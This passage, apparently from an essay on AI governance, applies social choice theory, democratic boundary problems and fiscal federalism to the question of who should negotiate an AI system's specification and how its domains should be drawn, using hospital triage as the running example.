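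William Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". People choose institutions as well as policies, and those who can foresee that different structures lead to different policies will carry their disagreement into the choice of structure. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, call this the most important criticism of Shepsle's approach, and it is now known as inheritability. In the inspection example, the budget officer and the patients' representative are not allowed to propose (4, 2), but they can propose new jurisdictions that lead to it.

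The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 had trouble of this kind. The delegates first gave the choice of president to the national legislature, switched to electors on 19 July, switched back five days later, and returned to electors in September. Riker, who studied the episode in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, observed that any fairly complicated situation often has no option that beats all the others. The reversals show that people can find the choice of an institution as hard to settle as an ordinary policy, though they alone do not prove a majority cycle, since delegates may have changed their minds or gone home.

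A determined majority in either chamber of Congress could override even the rules that protect its other rules, because the Constitution lets each chamber make its own. In the House of Representatives, one such protection is that suspending the standing rules takes two-thirds of members, unless the Rules Committee proposes the change. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, describes how a majority could override the Senate's protections. Under a standing rule, the Senate's rules continue from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a change to them takes two-thirds of those voting. The majority leader could declare that each new Senate starts afresh, and a simple majority could then reject the objections and adopt different rules. In 2013, a Senate majority did something similar when it ended filibusters of most nominations by voting to reinterpret the rules.

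According to Cox and McCubbins, Shepsle replied to Riker in 1986 by pointing out that the inheritability argument assumes each set of rules leads with certainty to one policy. If several sets of rules might produce the same policy, or if nobody can tell what a new set would produce, preferences over rules need not be as unstable as preferences over policies. Cox and McCubbins add that people have seen how the existing rules work, while untried ones are risky, so cautious legislators will tend to keep what they have.

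That explains well why the jurisdictions of an old legislature last. It has less force for AI, where few domains have been running long enough for anyone to know what their boundaries lead to, so a new partition is not much riskier than the existing one. The reply also explains stability rather than agreement, since uncertainty can stop people from overturning a boundary they would never have chosen together.

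Shepsle later accepted much of Riker's point. He writes in *The Rules of the Game* that his 1979 model took the rules as given, so it explained little about where they came from or how long they would last, and it did not allow for anyone breaking them. A group that governs itself cannot bind itself to its own rules, which last only while enough members have reason to keep them. Shepsle calls rules that meet this condition an equilibrium institution. People who lose under the rules keep looking for ways to change them. Fiorina and Shepsle write that losers can leave, introduce new options, change how others think about the issue, change the rules, or take the decision somewhere else. A patients' group that lost the negotiation over triage could try to move triage into a different domain by arguing that missed emergencies are a matter for the national safety regulator.

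Riker's argument does not imply that every choice of boundaries ends in a cycle. Economists and political scientists have identified several conditions under which people can settle such a choice, and AI deployments meet some of them better than others.

### Not knowing who will gain

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people can agree on rules more easily than on outcomes, because they don't know which side of future decisions they will be on. This is uncertainty about who will benefit from a rule, whereas the uncertainty in Shepsle's reply is about what the rule will lead to.

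Suppose the nine hospital users must choose a partition before they learn which of them will want a strict limit and which group each will join. If each cares only about their own hospital, and would dislike a limit that is too strict as much as one that is not strict enough, each should choose the partition that gives them the best chance of getting the limit they want. That chance is 5/9 with a single group, 7/9 with the middle partition and 8/9 with the last, so all nine would choose the last. Similarly, if each hospital network had an equal chance of being number 1, 2 or 3, every pairing would be worth one unit to it on average, so no network would have reason to object to any pairing.

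This solution requires people to be uncertain about their position, or willing to choose as if they were. People mostly know their position in existing AI deployments. A hospital expects to be a hospital next year, and the home dialysis patient knows she will still need the grid. They are less certain what their position will be in uses that nobody has built yet. A company that sells tutoring software may be selling triage systems in five years, and a healthy voter may by then be a patient. People might therefore agree today on how to assign new kinds of deployment to domains, even if they could not agree on how to divide the existing ones. Some, such as large AI developers, would still know too much, because they can expect to be on the developers' side of almost every negotiation, whatever the domain.

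### Ordering the options along a line

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting settles on the middle person's favourite when people's preferences can be arranged along a single line. His result could apply to boundaries if people disagreed only about one thing, such as how large a domain should be. If one person wants each hospital to negotiate for itself, another wants each region to do so and a third wants the whole country to form one domain, a majority vote would settle on regions.

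Preferences about size are not always so orderly. An AI company might most want a single worldwide specification, because it would only have to comply once. It might next prefer to negotiate separately with each hospital, where it would face weak opponents, and least want to face a strong regulator in each country. Suppose patients prefer hospitals to countries and countries to the world, while governments prefer countries to the world and the world to hospitals. The world then beats hospitals, hospitals beat countries and countries beat the world, each by two to one. This cycle occurs because the company prefers both the largest and the smallest units to the one in between.

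People also disagree about much more than how large a domain should be. They can divide AI deployments by sector, by severity of failure or by place, and the resulting domains can't all be ordered along a single dimension. Black's condition is most plausible when size is the only question left, for example when the hospitals of one country have agreed to negotiate about triage and only need to decide how many of them should share a specification. Even then, somebody who expects to lose has an incentive to raise a second issue, such as whether to include ambulance dispatch.

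Even when the options lie along a single line, which prevents cycles, the result can still be unfair to the minority. For example, when the nine hospital users care about all three hospitals, their options lie along a line, but the four who want strict limits lose at every hospital.

### Paying the losers

People who gain from a boundary could compensate those who lose. This works best when one partition produces more total value than the others, because the winners can then still come out ahead after compensating the losers.

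The hospital networks lack such a surplus. Whichever two join up, the total gain is 3 units, so payments can only change who gets them. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be what the three networks end up with after any payments. If any two can walk away and form their own domain, an arrangement is stable only if each pair already has at least the 3 units it could get alone:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3, x₃ + x₁ ≥ 3

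Adding these up gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 9, so the networks would need at least 4.5 units between them. They only have 3, so no set of payments stops the cycle. For example, if each network took one unit, two of them could pair up and take 1.5 each. If a domain of all three saved 5 units instead, equal shares would give each pair about 3.3 units, more than the 3 it could get by leaving, so the arrangement would hold.

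AI deployments may sometimes offer a surplus like this, since one shared specification can take less work to write and check than three separate ones. The compensation needn't be money. The grid operator could give the dialysis patient a battery that runs her machine through a blackout. She would then have much less reason to care who writes the rule for cutting off power. The battery would remove most of the spillover without moving any boundary.

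Compensation is harder when the loss has no obvious price or the losers are hard to identify. Parents who object to a school tutor's values are unlikely to accept money, and nobody knows in advance whose emergency a triage system will miss. People may also exaggerate their objections to get paid more. The parties also need a way to enforce the deal. Companies that trade under one country's law can go to court over a broken promise, but a government that promises compensation to people in another country may stop paying after the next election. Payments are therefore more likely to settle boundaries between hospitals in one country than those between countries.

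### Making boundaries costly to change

A boundary can also last because moving it causes losses. In the example with the hospital networks, each switch from one pairing to the next gives each of the two networks that vote for it one extra unit a year. If both would lose more from the switch itself than they expect to gain over the years, they stay where they are and the cycle never starts.

Some obstacles to moving a boundary arise without anyone deliberately creating them. If each domain had a world model and a proof of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, moving a boundary would mean redoing some of that work. Few AI deployments have anything like this today. A company can move a general-purpose model between domains with very little work. For example, it can turn an office chatbot into a medical adviser by rewriting its instructions and a contract. Rapid change also strengthens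 the incentive to redraw boundaries, since a new model may make a domain far more valuable to control.

Groups can deliberately penalise members who break an agreement. Cox and McCubbins argue that parties do this in the House of Representatives. The Democrats' rules required members to support the party's choices for Speaker and committee places, and rebels risked expulsion, which would strip them of their committee seats and seniority. A group of countries could do something similar for AI by recognising each other's safety certificates and withdrawing that recognition from any member that redrew the agreed domains on its own. The threat would work only on countries that valued access to the others' markets more than control over their own domain boundaries.

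Habit and expectation also help keep boundaries in place. Ordeshook, in *Constitutional Stability*, takes up Russell Hardin's idea that a constitution is a coordination device rather than a contract. People follow it because they expect others to, much as drivers keep to one side of the road. A boundary between AI domains could hold in the same way once regulators, companies and insurers had all organised their work around it, but they would first have to arrive at the same boundary.

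Cox and McCubbins mention the common complaint that, in explanations of this kind, costs can "explain anything". If a boundary lasts, the costs must have been high, and if it changes, they must have been low. The explanation is only useful if somebody measures the costs separately.

A boundary's survival also doesn't show that people prefer it. Fiorina and Shepsle discuss an example with four voters and five options, in which any change needs three votes. Four options beat one another in a cycle, while the fifth neither beats nor loses to any other. Voters who start with the fifth option keep it, but they never reach it if they start anywhere else. The outcome for the hospital networks also depends on the starting point when switching is expensive enough. If networks 1 and 2 happen to pair up first, network 1 keeps its 2 units a year and network 3 gets nothing, although a different first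 pairing would have been just as stable. Network 3 could fairly object that the order of events is no reason to leave it out.

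## Can a principle settle who takes part in each negotiation?

Votes on boundaries may cycle without settling, and whatever ends the cycle, such as the difficulty of switching boundaries, may exclude someone for no good reason. A principle that identified the right negotiating group would make the vote unnecessary. Democratic theorists have looked for such a principle because rule by the people also requires someone to decide who the people are.

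Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes his conclusion that the membership of a group "cannot be decided democratically", because a vote on membership requires first deciding who can vote. If a hospital asks its patients and staff to vote on whether insurers may join the negotiation over triage, it must first decide whether the insurers can vote too, and either choice already includes them in or excludes them from one decision. Holding an earlier vote to settle that starts a regress, because each vote requires a prior decision about who can vote.

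Arrhenius, in a paper also called *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, objects that Whelan overlooks the difference between democracy as a method and democracy as an ideal. A voting method needs voters before it can start, but an ideal such as self-rule might imply who they should be without a vote, which would end the regress. Theorists have derived several principles this way, and each implies a different negotiating group for hospital triage.

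### Everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Proponents of local negotiation seem to mean something like this by "relevant stakeholders". In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) attribute the principle's appeal to its simplicity. But Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that "affected" could mean actually, probably or possibly affected.

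Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the "actually affected" version of the principle is circular. The principle is supposed to tell us who should be in the group that makes a decision. But whom the decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in it.

Suppose a hospital can afford one improvement to its triage system, either a better test for heart attacks or an interpreter for patients who don't speak the local language. If the heart patients decide, they choose the test. That changes only their situation, so by the principle, they were the right people to decide. The same reasoning would support the patients who need an interpreter if they decided, because they would choose the interpreter.

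Suppose the hospital is full and has to divert patients to either its northern or its southern neighbour. Whichever neighbour decides will send the patients to the other, so the other should have decided.

In symbols, let d(G) be the decision that group G would make, and A(d) the people whom decision d affects. The principle asks for a group that satisfies

G = A(d(G))

The choice between the test and the interpreter has two such groups, and the choice of where to send patients has none.

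The obvious repair is to include everybody whom any of the options would affect. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks this matches most people's intuitions. But somebody also has to choose the options, which makes it hard to limit participation to the people those options would affect. The hospital could have spent the money on extra nurses, and the government could have spent it on schools or foreign aid. Any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another, so everyone in the world has a possible interest in the decision. Goodin accepts this and concludes that nearly everybody should ideally have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and suggests looking for feasible arrangements that come close.

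Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted separate negotiations partly to avoid combining the preferences of all humanity. On Goodin's reading, everyone is a relevant stakeholder in every specification, so each negotiation would have to combine those preferences anyway.

The "probably affected" version would keep the groups smaller, but it is still circular, because who is probably affected depends on who decides. The northern hospital will probably receive the diverted patients if the southern one decides, and probably won't if it makes the decision itself. The version also needs a cut-off for how likely someone must be to be affected, and the principle doesn't provide one. A local resident might have a one in five chance of needing the emergency department this year, someone from the next region one in 500, and a foreign tourist one in a million.

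A defender of the principle could instead fix the options in advance. If the only question is whether one region's hospitals should have a strict, medium or lax limit on missed emergencies, the answer makes little difference to most of the world. I think this is the best way to keep the principle local, but it works only after somebody has decided what the negotiation may cover, which is the other boundary a partition has to set.

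It is also unclear what coming close to Goodin's ideal would mean. Lagerspetz points out that if a worldwide vote is unworkable, a national vote isn't necessarily the next best option, since the same objections may apply to it. Closeness can also have several aspects. A hospital group might be closer to the ideal than a regional one in one respect, a regional group closer than a national one in another, and a national group closer than a hospital one in a third. Anyone ranking the three then faces the same kind of cycle as the three people who voted on the triage limit.

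### Including too many people

If the principle is so hard to apply, it might seem safest to include everyone. Goodin thinks this would do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz tests the idea on a decision that affects 1,000 people but is open to a million other voters.

Even if the million vote by coin toss, their votes don't cancel exactly. The gap between the two sides will average about 800 votes, nearly as many as the 1,000 in the affected group can cast. If those 1,000 all agree, they win about 84% of the time. If they split 600 to 400, their majority wins only about 58% of the time.

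Lagerspetz's own objection is that real people vote out of habit or prejudice rather than by tossing a coin. They also vote because they disapprove of how others live, as Ana disapproved of the novel Ben might read. If a thousand people's decision depends on the opinions of a million outsiders, the thousand are not governing themselves, so the right to exclude people can matter as much to self-rule as the right to take part.

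It is also unclear why being affected should entitle anyone to a say. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that the case for global democracy doesn't adequately specify how being affected by a decision is supposed to wrong someone. If a hospital buys a better triage system, the decision hurts the rival supplier that loses the contract, but hardly anyone would say the hospital had wronged that supplier.

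### A new public for every decision

Song also objects, as Whelan did, that if a group must consist of the people affected, its membership has to change with every decision. A triage specification might limit missed emergencies, false alarms and the use of patient records. False alarms affect staff most, while the limit on records affects everyone whose data the hospital holds, including people who have moved away. Applied strictly, the principle requires a separate group for each limit. But then no group could accept a few more false alarms in return for fewer missed emergencies, and making such trades is much of the point of negotiating.

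Ian Shapiro defends the principle by pointing out that courts have some experience working out whom an action has harmed. Song expects this to be much harder for policies that cross borders. If membership changed each time, she thinks, people would spend most of their energy arguing about who should have a say and little on the policy. Members of a temporary group would also have less reason to trust each other or to concede now in the hope of concessions later, and their representatives would hardly know whom they were representing.

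A standing group for everything to do with triage would avoid most of this, but it would give some members a vote on matters that don't affect them. Anyone who proposes it is therefore giving up some of the principle for stability. That seems sensible, but people could reasonably disagree about how much to give up.

### Everyone bound

The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision binds. Lagerspetz connects it with the history of the vote. During the French Revolution, the feminist Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. The principle avoids Goodin's circle because one can usually tell whom a law will bind before anyone decides its content.

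It has an odd result for triage, though. A specification binds the hospital, the developer and the staff who work with the system, but it doesn't require patients to do anything. On a narrow reading, patients therefore have no claim to take part in the negotiation, although some of them may die if the limits are too lax.

A broader reading covers everyone whom a decision coerces. Patients are more likely to qualify, since someone who arrives unconscious can't refuse the system's ranking or try another hospital. But the group this reading covers also expands. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, because they threaten anyone who might try to enter, so foreigners should help decide them. He concluded that the public to whom a democracy owes justification has no natural boundary. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, observes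 that even a law against theft applies to the whole world in this sense, because anyone who steals where it is in force will be punished there. A triage rule likewise applies to anyone who might one day arrive at the hospital.

According to Song, David Miller replies that outsiders could have a voice without an equal vote. Their representatives could address the legislature before it decides. The northern hospital could likewise put its case to the triage group without joining it, which would often be a good arrangement. Song doubts that a voice without an equal vote satisfies the principle. If coercing people requires their participation, outsiders should at least have an equal say in how much participation they get, and somebody would have to organise that decision first.

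Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, look for the best account of being subject to the law and conclude that even this account has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, which they think has to supplement it in any case. If they are right, being bound by a decision can't serve as a separate, narrower test of who takes part.

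### A say in proportion to stakes

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. This looks like the most promising reply to Goodin, because nobody has to draw a sharp line between members and outsiders. Everyone can take part, but people with little at stake have little weight and people with nothing at stake have none. Angell and Huseby defend a strict version in which a person's weight in each decision depends only on how much that decision affects her. The home dialysis patient would have a large say over power cuts and a separate, perhaps smaller, say over triage.

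Weighted voting can also protect minorities. Suppose that, of the nine hospital users, the four who want a strict limit would each gain 2 units from it, while the five who want a lax one would each lose 1 unit under the strict limit. The strict limit would lose by five to four if votes were equal, but win by eight to five if votes were proportional to stakes. When there are two options and people vote for the one that benefits them, weighting votes by stakes always picks the option with the larger total benefit.

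The difficulty is measuring the stakes. Someone has to compare a patient's risk of dying with a nurse's exhausting shifts, the same kind of comparison that made the weights in Harsanyi's sum contentious. Song notes that Brighouse and Fleurbaey rely on a theory of justice to make this comparison, so people who disagree about justice will disagree about the weights. People also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes. With three options, a single number per person may not be enough, since somebody can care a great deal about strict versus medium and very little about medium versus lax. And if the patient advocate, the nurse and the manager have equal stakes, their weighted votes cycle exactly as before.

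Small stakes also add up. Suppose a million people live near the hospitals that are negotiating, and each has a stake of 1. The same model serves 300 million people abroad, and if the developer has to retrain it to meet the new limits, each of them has a stake of one hundredth. Their stakes total 3 million, which gives them three-quarters of the influence. Song makes a similar point about American trade policy, which can affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of many US citizens. On this principle, those Latin Americans should have the greater voice. Giving people abroad most of the power may well be fair, but the negotiation would no longer be local.

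### Leaving it to the state

Song concludes that the state should normally mark the boundary. She starts from the view that democracy requires more than a voting procedure: people must also have equal rights and a roughly equal chance of influencing decisions, which depends on money, information and motivation. States can enforce rights and redistribute wealth. Their citizens are more likely to trust each other than people who meet for a single decision, and their representatives know in advance to whom they must answer. She admits that the prospects for political equality within states may be poor, but thinks they are worse in a worldwide public or in one that keeps changing. She also allows that the all-affected and coercion principles may adjust the boundary.

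For triage, a great practical advantage of this is that states already exist. A national government could write one specification for all its hospitals, or divide them into domains and choose the negotiating groups. It would then act much like the sponsor of an engineering project. But if it writes the specification, there is no local negotiation, and if it divides up the hospitals, it becomes the boundary-setter and its own political disputes will shape the result.

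Song's argument is also weaker for effects that cross borders. A government that answers to its own residents has little reason to care whether its demands on a developer make the model worse for patients abroad. Those patients' own governments could represent them in talks between states, but someone would still have to decide which states should take part and how much weight each should have.

### What the decision is for

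Valentini thinks the search for a general principle is a mistake. A rejected suitor is deeply affected by the refusal of his marriage proposal, but he has no right to vote on it. Candidates for a university post have more at stake than anyone else, yet it would be absurd to let them choose the winner. Pupils are under their teacher's authority, but she doesn't ask them to help set the exam. In each case, she argues, who should decide depends on the values the practice serves and on what is feasible. The interests of the people affected often matter to how a decision is made, even when those people shouldn't make it. Democracy is one arrangement among several, and people should use it where it serves values such as equality, stability and respect for rights.

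She supports this with her own experience. As an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union or in that year's US presidential election. She thought the American result would affect her more, yet she felt more aggrieved about the British one. One reason was that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, while a worldwide vote for the US president would not have been feasible. Another was that she had moved to Britain on the understanding that EU citizenship guaranteed her rights, and Britain seemed to be changing the terms on its own. She grants that this is debatable, since every member state had the right to leave. A similar claim could arise with AI. If a patient chose to have dialysis at home because the grid operator had promised her priority in a blackout, she would have a special claim to be heard before it withdrew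 the promise, even if others had just as much at stake.

For triage, Valentini's approach would probably favour a reasonable group: people who understand emergency medicine, and patients who can say how the system treats them. But her clearest examples are practices whose purpose most people understand and whose decisions already belong to somebody. The university may choose among several hiring procedures because the post is its own to fill. People may disagree about the purpose of a shared triage specification. A doctor may think it is to save as many lives as possible, a patients' group may care most about equal treatment, and a manager may want to keep the ward running. Each purpose supports a somewhat different group of participants, and it may be nobody's job to choose between them.

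### Steingrüber and Baum on affected stakeholders

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) address the closely related question of why affected stakeholders, rather than experts in ethics, should determine the rules that an AI system follows. Their answer starts from disagreement. If we knew which rules were right, we could justify imposing them by showing that they were right. Since we don't, the justification has a gap that a democratic decision is supposed to fill.

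One defense of democratic decisions is that they turn out better. People may know their own interests best, and under certain conditions a large majority is more likely to be right than any one person. Steingrüber and Baum reply that voters rarely meet those conditions, that people sometimes vote against their interests, and that a panel of experts could also decide by majority.

Another defence is that letting experts set the rules would be wrong whatever the results, either because it gives them illegitimate authority over other people or because it coerces people through the AI system. Steingrüber and Baum find the coercion argument more promising. Its proponents have to show that alignment can coerce users, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that experts could not prevent it in some other way, none of which is easy. An assistant that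 refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can switch to another assistant or go to the shop, though it might if everyone had to use it. Experts could therefore avoid much of the coercion by ensuring that people have several differently aligned systems to choose from.

This suggests one way to narrow a negotiating group. People who can't avoid a system have a stronger claim to a say than people who can easily leave. An unconscious patient clearly can't leave, so she has a strong claim. A family that can choose between several school tutors has a weaker claim, though a pupil whose school chooses for her may have a strong one.

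Steingrüber and Baum also describe a bootstrapping problem. A democratic process relies on assumptions that some affected people might reasonably reject, such as that votes should be equal, and the process can't justify those assumptions itself. They discuss this problem for the rules of voting and debate, but it applies equally to membership. Their example of a democratic approach includes everybody affected by an AI system's alignment, the principle that Goodin took to cover the whole world. They conclude that experts and democratic participation may each be insufficient alone. They favour combining the two, at least in some settings, with safeguards against AI monopolies, but leave open how to divide the work.

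### Who would negotiate the triage specification

The table applies each principle to five groups who might want a seat.

| Principle | Patients | Staff | Insurers | Neighbouring hospitals | People abroad using the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually affected | In | In | Depends on the limit chosen | Depends on the limit chosen | In only if the limit leads the developer to change their model |
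| Probably affected | In | In | Probably in | Depends on the cut-off | Probably out |
| Possibly affected | In | In | In | In | In |
| Bound by the rule | Out | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Coerced by the system | In | In | Out | Out | Out, unless a remote chance of becoming a patient counts |
| Proportional say | Large say | Moderate say | Small say | Varies | Tiny say each, possibly large in total |
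| The state | In, as residents | In, as residents | No separate seat | In through their residents, if in the same country | Out |
| Purpose of the practice | In | In | Probably out | Consulted | Probably out |

Every row includes staff, and only the narrowest leaves out patients. A hospital that negotiated without patients would therefore struggle to justify this on any plausible principle. To include them, it would have to find someone to represent them, because nobody knows who next year's emergency patients will be. Lagerspetz counts representation as participation only if the people represented can authorise whoever speaks for them, so an advocate picked by the hospital would not qualify.

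The principles disagree about almost everyone else, and this can change the result. In the earlier example, the majority preferences of the patient advocate, the nurse and the manager formed a cycle. Suppose an insurer joins them and prefers strict to medium and medium to lax, because missed emergencies lead to expensive claims. Strict now beats medium by three to one, medium beats lax by three to one, and strict ties with lax. Strict is then the only option that no other defeats, whereas the cycle remains if the insurer is excluded.

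An insurer therefore has reason to favour the all-affected principle, and a nurse who dreads false alarms has reason to prefer the narrower all-subjected one. Both may be sincere, and one of them may be right. On Arrhenius's distinction, a principle could be correct even if nobody voted for it. But people negotiate a specification because they can't convince each other which one is correct, and they mostly can't convince each other about who should negotiate either. They may be more certain that patients deserve a voice than that one missed emergency in 10,000 is acceptable. Where they agree on that much, a principle can rule out the worst negotiating groups, but somebody has to choose the principle before it can be used to select among the rest.

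## Can a principle settle where one domain ends and another begins?

A principle for choosing the participants works best after somebody has decided what they may negotiate about. That decision looks more technical than choosing the participants. Whether one specification should cover both hospital triage and the power grid seems to depend on how hospitals and grids work, which engineers can study without settling who has a right to vote.

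Researchers in three fields have looked for ways to tell whether a large problem can be split into independent smaller ones. Economists ask whether a decision's effects stay within the area where it is made. Social choice theorists ask whether what people want on one issue depends on the outcome of another, and computer scientists ask whether proofs about the parts of a system combine into a proof about the whole.

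### Effects that stay inside

Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, argued that responsibilities should be divided among levels of government so that the people who benefit from a public service are the same people who decide on it and pay for it. Von Hagen (2002), in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, explains that when a service also benefits people outside a government's territory, the government disregards them and provides too little. If the territory is too large, people who get nothing from a service help to decide on it and pay for it. Von Hagen calls this an "internality" and expects similar losses from it. Goodin saw no harm in giving a vote to people with nothing at stake, which left him with a worldwide electorate. Fiscal equivalence counts against domains that are too large as well as those that are too small, so it can at least suggest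 a boundary somewhere in between.

Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons why the benefits of services cross borders. The borders may be badly drawn, in which case redrawing them helps. Services also differ in how far their benefits reach, so no single set of borders suits them all. He concluded that the principle calls for different, overlapping jurisdictions, such as separate districts for schools and universities with different borders.

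A single AI deployment can do several kinds of harm that reach different distances. For a triage system, they might include the following.

| Harm | Who bears it | Smallest domain that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | People who come to this hospital | One hospital |
| Ambulances diverted because false alarms have filled the ward | Patients and staff of nearby hospitals | The region's hospitals |
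| A leak of patient records | Everyone whose records the hospital holds | Every place where former patients now live |
| A fault in the underlying model | Patients wherever hospitals use the model | All the developer's hospital customers |

Overlapping districts suit schools and universities because a town can change its school budget without affecting the university. A triage system is harder to divide this way. A separate group could perhaps set the rules for patient records, but missed emergencies and false alarms depend on the same setting. A group for the hospital and a group for the region would both have a claim to choose that setting, and the system can't use two different settings at once.

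Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) faced a similar difficulty in American metropolitan areas, where reformers wanted to merge a patchwork of local governments into one large one, which some people nicknamed "Gargantua". They proposed four criteria for the size of a public organisation:

- Control: the boundary should take in the events that the organisation has to manage. Pasadena suffered badly from smog, but the city covered too little of the Los Angeles area to do much about it.
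- Efficiency: the organisation should be large enough to provide its service cheaply.
- Political representation: the people whom a service affects should be among those whose interests the decision-makers take into account.
- Local self-determination: residents should have a large say in how they organise their own local government, even if they choose a size that scores worse on the other criteria.

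For triage, control over model faults favours a single domain covering every hospital that uses the model, while self-determination favours a separate domain for each hospital. Because the list doesn't weight the criteria, two people who accept all four can still draw different boundaries.

### The decentralisation theorem

Wallace Oates proved in 1972 that if providing a service centrally saves no money and its effects don't spill over between jurisdictions, having each local government provide the level that suits its jurisdiction is at least as good as any uniform level, and usually better. A small model shows how much this result depends on the two conditions.

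Suppose two regions have to decide how often to inspect their triage systems. Residents value each inspection at 6 units in the first region and 2 in the second. In either region, g inspections a year cost g²/2, so each one costs more than the last. Each inspection also reveals faults that hospitals in the other region can fix, which is worth s units to residents there.

The best number of inspections for a region is its own valuation plus s. If each region decides for itself, it ignores its neighbour's benefit and stops at 6 or 2. That loses s²/2 in each region, or s² in total. If a central government has to order the same number everywhere, its best choice is 4 + s, which is 2 too few for the first region and 2 too many for the second. That loses 4 units in total. With valuations b₁ and b₂, the comparison is

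loss from local decisions = s², loss from a uniform rule = ((b₁ − b₂)/2)²

When s is zero, local decisions lose nothing, as Oates's theorem implies. They remain better until s reaches 2, half the difference between the two valuations. A central inspectorate that saved more than 4 units in running costs would be better even without any spillover.

Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, report the same pattern in a richer model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, in which weak spillovers favour local decisions and strong ones favour central decisions. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, found one of the exceptions. If local governments spend more than the central one would, a larger spillover can make local decisions more attractive, because residents gain from their neighbours' higher spending.

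Responsibility can also go to a level between the smallest unit and the whole country. Shani and Reingewertz, in *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments*, add a regional tier to the usual model and find that it can deal with spillovers between neighbouring towns, leaving the national government with much less to do. Many countries already divide health care this way. In their table, adapted from an OECD survey, primary care is a local responsibility and secondary hospitals are a regional one. A single "health care" domain would therefore combine responsibilities that governments have found reasons to assign to different tiers.

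### Must a central rule be uniform?

In the model, the central government must order the same number of inspections in both regions. If it could order 6 + s inspections in one region and 2 + s in the other, it would lose nothing however large the spillover was, and there would be no reason to let the regions decide.

Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons why central governments rarely tailor services to each place. A central agency doesn't know what people in each place want, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some places more than others. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, objects that Oates originally made central provision uniform by definition, since he counted a central government that varied its services as the equivalent of a federal system. Breton also points out that real central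 governments vary their policies, as Canada's does when it regulates fishing differently on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. Where a policy is uniform, citizens may want it that way, as they do with the right to a passport.

A safety regulator could easily set a different limit for each hospital in one document, so a central specification doesn't technically have to be uniform. Of Oates's two reasons, the lack of information seems the stronger for AI. Nurses know how many false alarms they can handle in a shift, and a distant regulator doesn't. But the regulator could ask them, so this supports consulting local people more clearly than it supports letting them decide. Oates's second reason, the pressure for equal treatment, may not be a defect. Many people would want the same limit on missed emergencies everywhere because they think a patient's life matters equally wherever she falls ill.

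The gain from local decisions also depends on people agreeing more with those inside their domain than with those outside it. Suppose half the residents of each region value an inspection at 6 and half at 2, and each region settles on the average. Both regions choose 4, which is what the central government would have ordered if there were no spillover, so drawing a boundary between them brings no gain.

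Agrawal and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people sort themselves into like-minded communities by moving house, as economists have long hoped they would. One study found that metropolitan areas with more school districts had less income variation within each district, as sorting would predict. Another found that differences between communities had shrunk over time, when sorting should have widened them. Breton doubts that small communities are reliably more like-minded than large ones. Patients have even less opportunity to sort, because people don't choose where to live based on the local hospital's policy on false alarms.

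### What counts as a spillover

Much of this is a matter of fact. Hospitals can count the ambulances they divert, and surveys can give some idea of how far two regions' wishes differ. But somebody must first decide which effects to include in s. The death of a patient in a diverted ambulance clearly belongs there. It is less clear whether to include the effects on a neighboring hospital if its nurses leave for one where an excellent triage system makes the work more pleasant. Economists usually leave out effects that work only through wages and prices, because one side's loss is another's gain. The neighboring hospital's patients still wait longer, though, and may think their wait should count whatever its cause.

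The value of s is also contentious. To tell whether it exceeds half the difference between the regions' valuations, someone has to measure a delayed ambulance and an unwanted inspection on the same scale. Setting the weights in Harsanyi's sum requires the same kind of comparison.

A spillover doesn't always mean that the boundary is in the wrong place. Agrawal and colleagues describe matching grants, in which a central government pays part of the cost of local services that benefit outsiders. In the model, a grant of s units per inspection would lead both regions to choose the best number. Von Hagen warns that local governments can misstate their costs and the size of the spillover, and cites a study of US federal grants that found, at best, a very weak link between the grants and the spillovers. A central government can also set a minimum standard and let each region go beyond it. Either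 remedy needs an authority above the domains, with the power to raise money or enforce the minimum. In some models, neighbouring governments reach an efficient result by paying each other voluntarily, but Agrawal and colleagues suspect that these are exceptions.

Some harms would cross every domain boundary. Critch and Krueger (2020) discuss how AI could lead to human extinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, and note that preventing this involves many present and future stakeholders. No domain smaller than the world would include everyone harmed by extinction, and even the world's present population leaves out the people who would have lived later. Small local risks also add up. If 1,000 domains each accept a one in 100,000 chance a year of starting a global catastrophe, the total risk is about 1% a year. A group with a thousandth of the world's population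 would bear only a thousandth of the harm it risked, so it would have too little reason to be careful.

### Votes that do not depend on each other

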